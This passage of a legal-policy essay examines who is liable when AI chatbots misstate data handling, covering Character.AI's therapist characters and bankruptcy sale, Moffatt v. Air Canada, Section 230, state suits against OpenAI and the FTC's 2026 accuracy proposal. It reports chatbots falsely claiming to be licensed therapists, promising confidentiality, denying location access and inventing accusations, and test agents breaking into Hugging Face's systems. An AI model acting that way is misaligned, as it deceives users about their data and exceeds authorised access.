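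The disclaimers were also easy to miss when the groups ran their tests. On Character.AI's "Therapist", the warning was in smaller text than the claim to be a licensed therapist, and it disappeared after the first few messages. Meta's notice that messages were AI-generated and might be inaccurate also disappeared. After the testers stopped using Character.AI, they received emails promoting ten different therapist characters, with some emails arriving more than two weeks later. Having sent these emails, Character.AI is in a weak position to argue that users should have treated the therapists as a game.

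Character.AI could fix much of this with a more specific notice beside the text box, stating that the company stores chats and may use them to train its models, even if a character says otherwise. The notice would have to stay on the screen, since a user might not ask about privacy until the conversation turns to something painful. The company could also make characters step out of their roles to answer questions about data, though this would require keeping personas from overriding facts.

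### What a user risks by believing the promise

Confidentiality is almost certainly material to someone confiding in a therapist. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) covers state attorneys general's objection to the sale. The attorneys general say users told Character.AI's "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Two events in 2026 show what can happen to chats like these.

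In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York ruled in February 2026 that attorney-client privilege did not protect a criminal defendant's conversations with Anthropic's Claude about his case. One reason was that Claude is not a lawyer. Another was that the defendant could not reasonably have expected the chats to be confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect users' chats, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities.

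The ruling suggests that a court deciding whether chats are confidential will look at the company's policy. However, it is one trial court's decision about one kind of privilege, and it did not depend on anything Claude had told the defendant about privacy. Federal courts generally protect what patients tell licensed psychotherapists, and someone who believed Character.AI's "Therapist" might assume they had the same protection. They would probably have neither a licensed therapist nor a confidential conversation. A user in a custody dispute, for example, might well not mention drug use if they knew this.

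The second event was the sale of Character.AI. Its owner, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and set out to sell its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The company stores every exchange between users and characters on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). The assets for sale included chats from more than 21 million US accounts, about 2.1 million of which belonged to minors.

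Forty-two attorneys general objected. Constantin reports that they quoted a line from Character.AI's privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". (The consumer groups may therefore have overstated their 2025 claim that the terms allowed the companies to sell users' data.) The states also argued that nothing in the deal would require the buyer to follow the privacy policy or honour requests to delete data.

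The lead bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed on 13 November, one day before Character.AI selected it. The judge approved it as lead bidder on condition that Character.AI reveal its backer, according to Dupré (2026), *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

On 2 December, Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that this was a sale to a "data buyer". It said the new owner would keep the service running, and that chat histories would transfer so users could continue their conversations. It also said the buyer was committed to maintaining its privacy standards and would not receive under-18s' accounts. That exclusion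 may miss children who gave a false birthdate, which Kentucky says is easy to do. The sale still needs the bankruptcy court's approval, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

Character.AI reasonably argues that transferring chats to a new operator differs from selling them to an advertiser. Many users would probably rather keep their characters than see the service close. But if a therapist character promised a user confidentiality, that user is unlikely to have expected an investment firm's new company to acquire the conversation.

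The two promises also have different legal effects in the bankruptcy. Federal law restricts the sale of personal information if the company had told customers about a policy against transferring it. The attorneys general can therefore try to rely on the statement about not selling data. A character's promise of confidentiality is probably not a "policy" in this sense, even if it was the only privacy statement the user read.

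The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed in November would also limit misled users' options. According to Rijo (2026), *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, it called for a court order that would transfer the chats without further consent and find the buyer not liable for "any user interactions" with Character.ai before the sale closes. If the judge approves those terms, someone who trusted a therapist character's promise in 2025 could probably sue only the bankrupt seller over it.

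## Air Canada's chatbot: whose statement is it?

Regulators have mostly assumed that a company is responsible when its software misleads a customer. The FTC did not argue the point over Ashley Madison's automated messages, and neither did Utah over My AI's assurance that it was safe to use. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal had to give reasons for holding a company responsible, because Air Canada denied that it was liable for what its website's chatbot had told a customer. The case was about a refund, but the question of whose statement it was would also arise if the chatbot had misstated how the airline handles data.

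### The refund advice

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on Air Canada's site that said the airline did not accept such requests after the trip.

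Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and, five days later, a ticket back for C$845.38, then applied for the refund well within the 90 days. Air Canada did not pay. In February 2023, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. A representative admitted that the reply contained "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said Air Canada had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot.

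### Why the tribunal held Air Canada responsible

Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading representation, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It gave no reason for this position. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", though Air Canada may not have put its argument that strongly. Taken literally, the argument would also free a company from liability for what its human staff told customers.

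Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. On this reasoning, it doesn't matter who wrote the words or whether anyone at the company knew about them, and the same would be true for an assistant inside a company's app.

The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of the website against another. This may be the most useful part of the decision for false statements about data, because Rivers found Moffatt's reliance reasonable even though the misleading reply itself linked to the correct rule. Justice Thawley took a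 similar view of the links on Google's screens.

Rivers awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what he calculated the bereavement fares would have cost. With interest and tribunal fees, the total came to C$812.02.

### How far the ruling reaches

*Moffatt* is a small-claims ruling that other courts do not have to follow. Law360 Canada's *Air Canada's Chatbot case* describes the tribunal as the equivalent of Ontario's Small Claims Court. The tribunal decided the case without an oral hearing, under rules that let it accept evidence a court might exclude. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. Parties can ask a higher court to review the tribunal's decisions, as happened in another airline dispute, *Air Passenger Rights v. WestJet Airlines Ltd* (B.C. Supreme Court, 2025).

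Air Canada relied on terms in its contract with passengers but never gave the tribunal a copy, so Rivers did not have to decide whether they protected the airline. A better-prepared company might produce terms of service telling users not to rely on what its assistant says. Such terms could matter in a private claim, but they would probably matter less to a regulator, which asks what reasonable users understood and knows that few read the terms.

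Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked either. Moffatt used it less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may well have given answers that somebody at the airline had scripted. If so, the facts resemble Snapchat's false FAQ answer more than My AI's denial that it knew users' locations. Rivers's reasoning would cover both, but he did not have to consider a statement that nobody had written in advance.

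The legal test also differs from the FTC's. Negligence depends on whether the company took reasonable care, so an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won. Under Section 5, care is not a defence to deception. But Moffatt also had to prove a loss, which was easy because the tickets had prices. Someone who types in a diagnosis after being falsely told that the company won't store it may have no loss that a tribunal could calculate. The Alexa users have already met this problem in their class action. *Moffatt* therefore helps misled users more in attributing a chatbot's statement to the company than in recovering money.

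### Laws that rule out blaming the software

Two American states have passed laws addressing the kind of argument Air Canada made. Under Utah's 2024 AI law, as enacted, a business accused of violating the consumer protection statutes enforced by the state's Division of Consumer Protection cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the unlawful statement. The Division is also suing Snap, and this law may be part of the reason it saw no need to argue that My AI's words were Snap's.

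The Utah rule only removes a defense, so the state still has to prove that the statement violated one of the underlying statutes. If that statute requires a business to have acted knowingly, the company can still argue that nobody knew what the assistant was telling people.

California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, when sued over harm, that the AI caused it autonomously. They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or that another company was partly at fault. If a My AI user sued in California, Snap and OpenAI could therefore each blame the other, but neither could argue that the model acted autonomously. The law is written for plaintiffs who have suffered harm, so it is less clear what it adds when the state sues over a misleading statement.

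Elsewhere, a regulator would have to rely on general principles. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) repeats the advocacy group's view that "No law has an AI exemption." That seems right, but it doesn't fully answer a more careful version of Air Canada's argument. A company could concede that its chatbot is not a legal person but argue that nobody made the statement, because no one at the company chose, wrote or knew of it.

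This argument conflicts with deception law, which starts from what the consumer was led to believe. The company put the assistant in its product to answer questions and benefits when people trust the answers. If the false answers were attributed to no one, a company could avoid responsibility for customer service by automating it.

### Ferguson's remarks about tools

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has taken a similar view of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as making purchases or running code. He spoke at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, after agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan's column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that Ferguson criticised humanlike descriptions of agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability.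 "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) summarises his position more broadly, saying that businesses using agents remain responsible when something goes wrong.

These remarks are a good sign that the FTC under Ferguson would reject a separate-entity defence, although he made them at a public event rather than when deciding a case. They apply less clearly to false statements about data, because nobody tells an assistant to misstate the retention period. People who agree that a company is responsible for its tools may still disagree about whether it should be liable for deception when a tool malfunctions.

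He also insisted that audit trails "tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan takes this to mean that companies will need detailed logs of who authorised an agent's task and what limits applied. When a model gives a false answer about data, the most useful records would be the system prompt and any tool results it received. These would show whether the deployer had supplied the right retention period and the model ignored it, or the deployer had supplied nothing.

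Two years earlier, Ferguson, then a commissioner, had dissented from the FTC's settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. His fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined the dissent. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Ferguson argued that the unfairness part of Section 5 requires proof of substantial injury that consumers could not avoid. He also objected to penalising a developer because other people could use its general-purpose tool deceptively. After he became chairman, the FTC concluded that the original action did not meet the requirements of Section 5 and placed an undue burden on innovation, and it vacated the order by the end of 2025.

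The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. Rytr's customers asked for a review and then decided whether to publish it. If anyone was deceived, it was a shopper who later read the review, and the customer did the deceiving. But a user who asks an assistant whether the company keeps their chats has not asked for anything false. If the answer is false, the company's product misleads its user about the company's own conduct, with no third party involved. A company that cited Rytr in defence of its own assistant would be applying Ferguson's objection well beyond the situation it addressed.

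### Who should answer for a false statement about data

Developers have a better argument from Rytr when another company offers their model to consumers. Two useful questions are who knows how the product handles data and who controls what the assistant tells people about it.

| Arrangement | Who knows the data practices | Who controls the answer | Who should be responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own assistant, such as ChatGPT | The developer | The developer, through training, the system prompt and tools | The developer |
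| A deployer using another company's model, such as Snap with My AI | The deployer, except for what the developer does with the messages it receives | Mainly the deployer, through the system prompt and tools, though the developer trained the model | The deployer, and sometimes the developer too |
| A character that a user created, such as those on Character.AI | The company running the platform | Mainly that company, whose model writes the replies, with some influence from the character's creator | The company running the platform |

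A developer with its own assistant can hardly blame anyone else for its false statements. The people who train the model may never speak to those who run the servers, but they work for the same company, which can arrange for them to talk.

A deployer should usually be responsible to its users even though it did not train the model. Snap chose OpenAI's model, wrote the instructions for My AI, knew that it was passing users' cities to OpenAI, and could have asked My AI about location before the launch. Users saw only one product, and many of them probably did not know that OpenAI was involved.

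However, the deployer doesn't know everything about how user data is handled. If a Snapchat user asks My AI how long "you" keep their messages, the full answer depends on how long Snap and OpenAI each keep them. Snap needs OpenAI to disclose its own practices and report any changes. If OpenAI gave Snap incorrect information and My AI repeated it, Snap would still be responsible for the mistake, although it might be able to recover its costs from OpenAI under their contract.

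The developer could also reasonably be held partly responsible. Suppose a model tends to tell users that it stores nothing, whichever product it is in. A dental practice that uses the model to book appointments cannot retrain it and may not think to test it. The developer is much more able to notice the problem, because it affects every customer at once. Ferguson's objection in Rytr has some merit here, since the developer has supplied a general-purpose tool and cannot know each deployer's storage rules. But Rytr's customers could decide what to do with the text, whereas the dental practice doesn't see the answer before the patient does. Holding the developer liable seems most justified when it knew about the false answers and neither fixed them nor warned its customers. Otherwise, it makes sense for regulators to start with the deployer.

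Holding the creators of user-made characters responsible would achieve very little. Creators can't see what the company stores, and the therapist characters promised confidentiality even though their creators had probably never thought about privacy. The exception is a creator who writes the false statement themselves, for instance in a greeting that promises "nobody will ever store our chats". The platform could then argue that it was only hosting someone else's words.

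### Why Section 230 is a poor fit

That argument relies on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by someone else. This is why people defamed on a forum generally have to sue the person who wrote the post. The protection does not cover content that the service was responsible, even "in part", for creating or developing.

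An assistant's claims about its own data handling rarely come from anyone but the companies that provide it. When My AI told David An that it did not have his location, he had only asked a question. OpenAI's model composed the answer under Snap's instructions, so it is hard to see who other than those two companies could have been responsible for developing it.

Courts have also distinguished between hosting content and making promises. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a woman sued Yahoo for not removing fake profiles of her that her former boyfriend had posted, even though an employee had promised to remove them. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 blocked her claim that Yahoo had negligently failed to remove the profiles, but not her claim that it had broken its promise. An assistant's statement "I've deleted your file" looks much more like Yahoo's promise than the boyfriend's profiles.

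The counterargument is that a language model has no information of its own and recombines other people's text in response to a user's prompt. Section 230 has long protected services that use software to select, rank and excerpt other people's content, and one could see a model's reply as a very fine-grained excerpt. A user's leading question may also shape the answer.

This is a decent argument for some replies. If an assistant searches the web and reports that a named forum user believes the app deletes chats after a week, the information comes from somebody else. The argument is much weaker when no such source exists. OpenAI's training text could not have contained information about whether Snap had put An's city in the prompt that day. The model may have picked up the wording of its denial from other people's writing, but Snap's product turned that wording into a false claim about An's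 data.

Section 230 would help a platform most with the creator's greeting, because a user wrote all of it. A regulator could still accuse the platform of failing to warn people that its characters give false assurances, much as Kentucky has done with Character.AI. That claim is about the platform's own silence, but the company would probably still raise Section 230 as a defense, and perhaps free speech.

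### What the states allege against OpenAI

The state lawsuits against OpenAI could have tested whether a chatbot's false answer is a misrepresentation by the company, but so far the states have mostly relied on what OpenAI itself told people about ChatGPT.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. In its deceptive practices count, Florida alleges that they falsely assured the public, through marketing and public statements, that ChatGPT is safe, can carry out complex tasks and goes through adequate safety testing. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* cites LinkedIn advertisements that assured parents of "always-on teen safety protections". Florida uses ChatGPT's replies mainly as evidence that such assurances were false.

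Florida comes closer in one item of the count, which alleges that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as humanlike, partly by having it call itself "I" and write as though it had feelings. That wording appears in ChatGPT's replies, so Florida is treating at least the style of those replies as a representation by OpenAI. It also alleges that this style makes users, especially young ones, more willing to share information. If a court accepts that a chatbot's style can be a misrepresentation by the company, it should have little difficulty accepting that a false factual claim such as "I don't store this" can be one too.

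Florida's deception count does not include a false answer about data handling. The state pleads its main allegations about data, that OpenAI collected children's information without proper notice or parental consent, as an unfair practice. EPIC notes that Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from collecting and processing minors' data without such safeguards.

The complaint describes one statement that comes close. Drawing on a family's lawsuit, Florida alleges that ChatGPT told Joshua Enneking, who later died by suicide, that it would alert the authorities if he gave specific plans for imminent suicide, and then did not. The statement concerned what would happen to the contents of his chat, and by the family's account it was false. Florida lists it among examples of ChatGPT causing harm but does not separately plead it as a misrepresentation.

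If Florida did plead answers like this as deceptive, it could seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation. A violation is willful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive. A company that had test results showing a false answer and kept giving that answer to users would have a weak defense under that standard.

Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but share lawyers and long passages of text. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, say the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, and a parallel charge is that it falsely presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". ChatGPT's dangerous advice and encouragement of delusions appear as examples of the harm. In another *A view from DC* column, Zweifel-Keegan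 lists Arizona's counts, including false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and app store ratings. Arizona also alleges that OpenAI deceived people by hiding its use of humanlike and flattering behaviour to make them dependent. As the two articles describe them, none of these theories is based on a false answer from ChatGPT about data. Montana accuses OpenAI of collecting minors' data and precise location data without consent, but that complaint is about the collection itself.

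OpenAI responded that it has built safety protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Texas has also sued over ChatGPT's alleged harmful advice and addictiveness, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California followed in November with a suit over what it calls deceptive safety claims, Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports.

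The states' approach makes sense as litigation because OpenAI plainly made the statements in its advertisements, so nobody has to argue about who was speaking. A state could do the same for data handling by collecting ChatGPT's false answers about how long data is kept or where it is stored, and presenting them as proof that ChatGPT is less reliable than OpenAI claimed. But this would work only against a company that had advertised its assistant as reliable. If a deployer made no such claims, the regulator would have to argue, as Moffatt did, that the assistant's answer was itself the company's statement.

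## The FTC's 2026 proposal on AI accuracy: does an unintended error count?

Even if a court accepts that an assistant's answer is the company's own statement, the company could still argue that the answer was an honest mistake by imperfect technology. The FTC gave that argument some support in July 2026, when it proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy. Under the proposal, a company deceives users when it secretly designs its system to pursue goals other than accuracy, but errors due to the limits of the technology do not in themselves break the law.

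### What the FTC proposed

The FTC (2026) released the proposal on 1 July by a vote of 2-0 and invited comments until the end of the month. President Trump had required it the previous December in an executive order directed mainly at state AI laws. The FTC was especially concerned about a Colorado law, which it argued could push companies to alter accurate answers to avoid liability for discrimination. The proposal's main examples are about ideology rather than data.

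The FTC's argument starts from advertising. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the FTC quoted Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". It concluded from claims like these that AI companies have promised to aim for "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". It also cited a Forbes column reporting that more than 90% of users do not check AI answers further.

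The FTC reasons that companies that have made that promise probably deceive users if they steer a system, without telling users, towards objectives that users did not choose and would not expect. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) lists the agency's examples, including adjusting factual answers to fit an ideology and avoiding politically sensitive topics. The FTC accepts that AI systems balance many aims, such as brevity and clarity, and does not object to companies blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks.

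A company can avoid liability through a disclosure to users, which the FTC wrote would have to "make clear" that the company puts other objectives ahead of the ones users asked for or would expect. The more surprising the objective, the more prominent the disclosure has to be. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that even a clear disclosure may not be enough if the company shows it once and later marketing obscures it.

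The FTC addresses hallucinations in a footnote. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency's view is that hallucinations resulting from technological limitations do not by themselves raise a Section 5 concern, but a company may break the law by misrepresenting how often they happen.

The FTC does not seem to have finalised its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Spencer Fane's lawyers thought it might do so by the autumn, but the Federal Register still listed the statement as proposed at the end of August.

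Even a final version of the statement would not bind anyone. Sayyed points out that courts now interpret statutes such as Section 5 without deferring to the agency's view. States also enforce their own laws. In a joint comment, State Attorneys General (2026) agreed with the FTC that consumers rely on AI companies' public statements, but the states do not have to adopt the FTC's footnote on hallucinations. The statement would mainly indicate which cases the FTC is likely to bring.

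### Does the footnote cover a false answer about data?

On a narrow reading of the proposal, an unintended error doesn't count as deceptive. The FTC reads the companies' marketing as a promise about what their systems aim to do. If a system aims for an accurate answer and misses, the company has kept that promise, so excluding hallucinations makes sense. This reading also explains how the FTC can treat design and error differently while insisting that a company's motives are irrelevant. The design matters because it determines whether the company's claim about the system's aims was true.

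The statement "We delete your chats after 30 days" is false if the company keeps them longer, regardless of the system's objective. Under the ordinary test for deception, a regulator could challenge that statement directly, without relying on the implied promise of accuracy.

A company would prefer to read the footnote as a general assurance that the FTC will not pursue hallucinations on any subject. The agency's lawyers might accept that reading when choosing cases. PPC Land reports that the FTC cites its decision to drop the Rytr order as evidence that it avoids burdening AI companies unnecessarily. Sayyed wants the agency to keep and expand the footnote.

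But even the broad reading covers only errors that come from the limits of the technology, and many false answers about data occur because the deployer never gave the model the correct information. If a deployer knows how long it keeps chats but leaves this out of the system prompt, the technology has not failed. Adding it would cost almost nothing, so the deployer can hardly blame a lack of resources either. The footnote fits better when the deployer supplied the right rule and the model misstated it anyway.

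Other false answers may come from design choices. Snap instructed My AI not to mention users' locations unless they were relevant. If that instruction produced the denials, Snap steered My AI away from an honest answer without telling anyone, even if the company only meant to avoid unsettling people. A deployer that tells a companion character to always be reassuring may likewise have put reassurance ahead of accuracy.

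The clearest violation would be a company instructing its AI to play down data collection so that users keep typing. None of the cases discussed so far shows a company doing this, but the FTC's theory would easily cover it, and Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) notes that profit is one of the motives the agency had in mind. Although the proposal was written with ideology in view, it may be more useful against a company that hides a commercial aim, because the user's expectation is much easier to establish. Users who ask whether an app stores their messages don't expect the answer to put the company's interest in collecting more of them ahead of the truth.

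### Earlier guidance and the current investigation

In January 2024, when Lina Khan chaired the FTC, its staff published a blog post warning companies that sell access to AI models to honour their commitments about customers' data, regardless of how or where they made them. The post was about commitments that people at a company had made in marketing or terms of service, such as a promise not to train on a customer's data. It did not discuss promises that a model makes on its own, though "regardless of how or where" could easily include promises made in a chat window.

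The FTC has since taken down some of the AI guidance that its staff published under Khan. This doesn't change companies' obligations, because staff posts never had the force of law and Section 5 itself prohibits a company from misdescribing what it does with data. The Snapchat complaint also gives companies much better notice of that rule than a blog post does.

The FTC's recent AI cases also concern statements made by people. The agency challenged companies' claims about their own products, including the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text, a chatbot's supposed ability to replace a lawyer, and AI systems for recognising faces and spotting weapons. It did not need to decide in any of these cases whether a sentence composed by a model can be deceptive.

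In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency was seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Investigators will probably compare the policies with what the companies do with users' data, as the FTC did with Snapchat and OkCupid. They could also compare them with what ChatGPT and Claude tell users about their data, but there is no public sign that they are doing so.

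### Do the critics' objections reach a false claim about data?

Many comments on the proposal were hostile. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre generally wary of heavy regulation, warned the FTC against becoming the judge of whether individual chatbot answers are true or balanced. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation often call for tougher action against technology companies, but in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) they asked the agency to withdraw the statement.

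Critics often object that "accuracy" has no clear meaning for a system that answers questions about everything. The law firm ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the FTC misunderstands how companies build these models. Sayyed points out that a request for marriage advice has no single best answer, so the FTC could not measure how far a system had departed from one.

This is convincing for marriages, but the question of how long a company keeps a chat has a correct answer, and the company knows it. Sayyed himself would limit the FTC's theory to claims the FTC can verify objectively, such as whether a system "avoided specified data". A statement about storage or location access seems to fall well within that limit.

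The free speech objection is more serious. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, argue that the FTC can police only commercial speech, which is at its core speech that proposes a transaction, and that most AI answers are not commercial. They compare assistants to encyclopedias. In 1910 Britannica promised readers the "sum of human knowledge". The FTC later brought cases against encyclopedia publishers over their sales practices, but it never checked whether the entries were objective.

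The comparison helps show why data handling is different. If an encyclopedia contained a page falsely assuring buyers that the publisher kept no record of their payment details, that page would appear alongside the entries but describe the publisher's dealings with its customers. Printing the claim there rather than on an order form seems very unlikely to protect the publisher.

A court would probably start from *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), in which the Supreme Court held that a contraceptive maker's informational pamphlets were commercial speech. The pamphlets were advertisements, they referred to a specific product, and the company had an economic motive for sending them. The Court found the combination of these factors sufficient, though no single one was. An assistant's answer about its own data handling refers to a specific product. It does not look like an advertisement,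 although it may persuade someone to keep using the service.

An economic motive is harder to establish. The company gains when users trust its product with more information, but nobody there decided to make this particular claim. Szóka and colleagues consider an economic motive essential, so they could argue that an accidental falsehood doesn't qualify. But the motive probably lies in offering an assistant that answers customers' questions about the service. A company has the same motive when it hires help-desk staff, even if one of them gets something wrong.

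Szóka and colleagues also make an awkward concession when they write that "the developers of those systems" are speaking when AI systems answer questions. A developer that relies on this to claim free speech protection can't easily argue in the same case that a false answer about its servers was nobody's statement.

Whether an assistant's answer counts as commercial speech matters most when the error is unintended. The government may ban commercial speech that misleads people, even if the speaker didn't know it was false. False statements outside commerce generally have constitutional protection unless they fall into an exception such as fraud, and ICLE stresses that proving fraud takes more than showing a statement was false. If a court treated the assistant's answer as ordinary speech, a regulator might be able to act only against a company that knew about the error.

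The three groups accept that the FTC has "ample authority" over AI companies' data practices, security representations and marketing, but say it may not regulate the substance of the systems' output. A chatbot's false statement that "we don't keep your chats" is both output and a claim about data practices. It seems to belong with data practices, because the FTC can check it against the company's servers without judging anyone's opinions. The groups' fear of an official truth standard is reasonable, but the FTC doesn't need one to establish whether a company kept the chats.

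Their objection to forced disclosures doesn't apply to claims about data handling either. Critics say the FTC would make companies confess to an ideology, whereas the Supreme Court allows it to require only "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in commerce. A notice that the company stores chats for two years easily qualifies. The groups suggest the government might also be able to make companies publish their system prompts, and cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency of this kind. If Snap had published My AI's prompt, users could have seen that it included their city.

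Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to a character on Character.AI, died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the characters' replies. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando declined to hold at that stage that the replies were speech and let most of the case proceed. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

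*Garcia* leaves regulators some room to argue that chatbot output isn't speech, but they would be unwise to rely on it. ICLE cites several rulings that protect search engine results, and a higher court could well extend them to chatbots. A case about data handling is safer if it would succeed even when a court treats the output as speech.

ICLE also argues that competition discourages inaccuracy, because dissatisfied users can switch assistants. This probably works for answers that people can judge, but it works poorly for claims about storage, since a user who wrongly believes that the company deleted a file has no reason to be dissatisfied. Sayyed similarly argues that the FTC's 1983 statement supports restraint where a product is cheap, often used and easy to evaluate. He acknowledges that some AI outputs are harder to evaluate than others, and a claim about a company's servers must be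 among the hardest.

### How much a warning about mistakes protects the company

Nearly every provider tells users that its assistant can be wrong, and ICLE collected these warnings. OpenAI says accuracy "will never reach 100%". Anthropic warns in its terms that outputs may contain material inaccuracies "even if they appear accurate", and tells users not to rely on them without checking. DeepSeek describes outputs in its terms as "for your reference only". ICLE thinks such warnings leave little basis for saying that a reasonable user expects perfect accuracy.

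Warnings like these helped OpenAI win *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that a Georgia state court decided in May 2025. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving a gun rights group. ChatGPT invented an allegation that Mark Walters had embezzled the group's money. Walters, a radio host, had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. OpenAI had warned users about errors, and ChatGPT had told Riehl during the exchange that it could not open the link he gave it. Riehl also had other material about the lawsuit and soon worked out that the allegation was false. Her other reasons included that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any damage.

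Unlike Riehl, someone who asks ChatGPT how long OpenAI keeps chats has no court filing to compare with the answer, and often no reason to doubt it. The answer is also about OpenAI's own conduct, which the company should know better than anyone. A defamation claimant like Walters must prove fault, but the FTC does not have to. The ruling therefore gives a company a decent argument about what reasonable users believe, but the ruling's other grounds would not help much against a charge of deception.

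Deception law is also stricter about disclaimers. In *Removatron v. FTC* (1989), a case about a hair removal machine, a federal appeals court held that a disclaimer must be prominent and unambiguous enough to change the apparent meaning of the claim. Otherwise, it leaves the customer with two contradictory messages. Sayyed, who criticises most of the proposal, thinks the FTC's treatment of disclaimers is consistent with cases like this one.

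The warning "This assistant can make mistakes" makes a user at most slightly less confident in the statement "we don't store your chats"; it doesn't change what the statement means. Even someone who takes the warning seriously and thinks the assistant is right 95% of the time would still conclude that the company probably isn't storing anything. The instruction to check elsewhere is also of limited use, because users can't inspect the company's servers and can at best find the relevant policy.

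Warnings would carry more weight if users had learned that assistants are especially unreliable about themselves. Experienced users do tend to distrust what a model says about its own workings, but most people don't have that experience. A company that wants to rely on this distrust could create it with a specific warning, shown beside the answer, that the assistant can't see how the company stores data and that the settings page shows this. Users who read that warning would treat the answer as a guess.

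Even under its own footnote, the FTC could still challenge a company's advertisement that its assistant rarely makes mistakes. The assistant's false answers about data would then be evidence against that claim.

### Four possible rules for unintended errors

The strictest way regulators and legislators could deal with honest mistakes is to hold the company liable for every false answer about its data handling. This is close to current law under Section 5, and the best argument for it is that the company knows the facts and the user doesn't. The regulator also wouldn't have to prove what anyone at the company knew, which is difficult when the evidence is in the company's files.

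A language model will occasionally get almost anything wrong. If an assistant answers ten million questions a year about data handling and gets one in a thousand wrong, it gives 10,000 false answers. At the current maximum of $53,088 per violation, a company already bound by an FTC order could in theory owe more than $530 million. No court is likely to award that much, but a cautious company might still have its assistant refuse all questions about privacy.

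ICLE warns that overbroad liability may leave consumers with less information, as would clearly happen if assistants refused questions about data handling. People would go back to policies that many can't follow. The assistant also couldn't tell a worried user that the app does have their location, which is when an honest answer is most useful. The danger is smaller for simple questions, such as whether the company trains on chats, because a person at the company can approve one answer for the assistant to give every time. It is greater when the answer depends on the user's settings.

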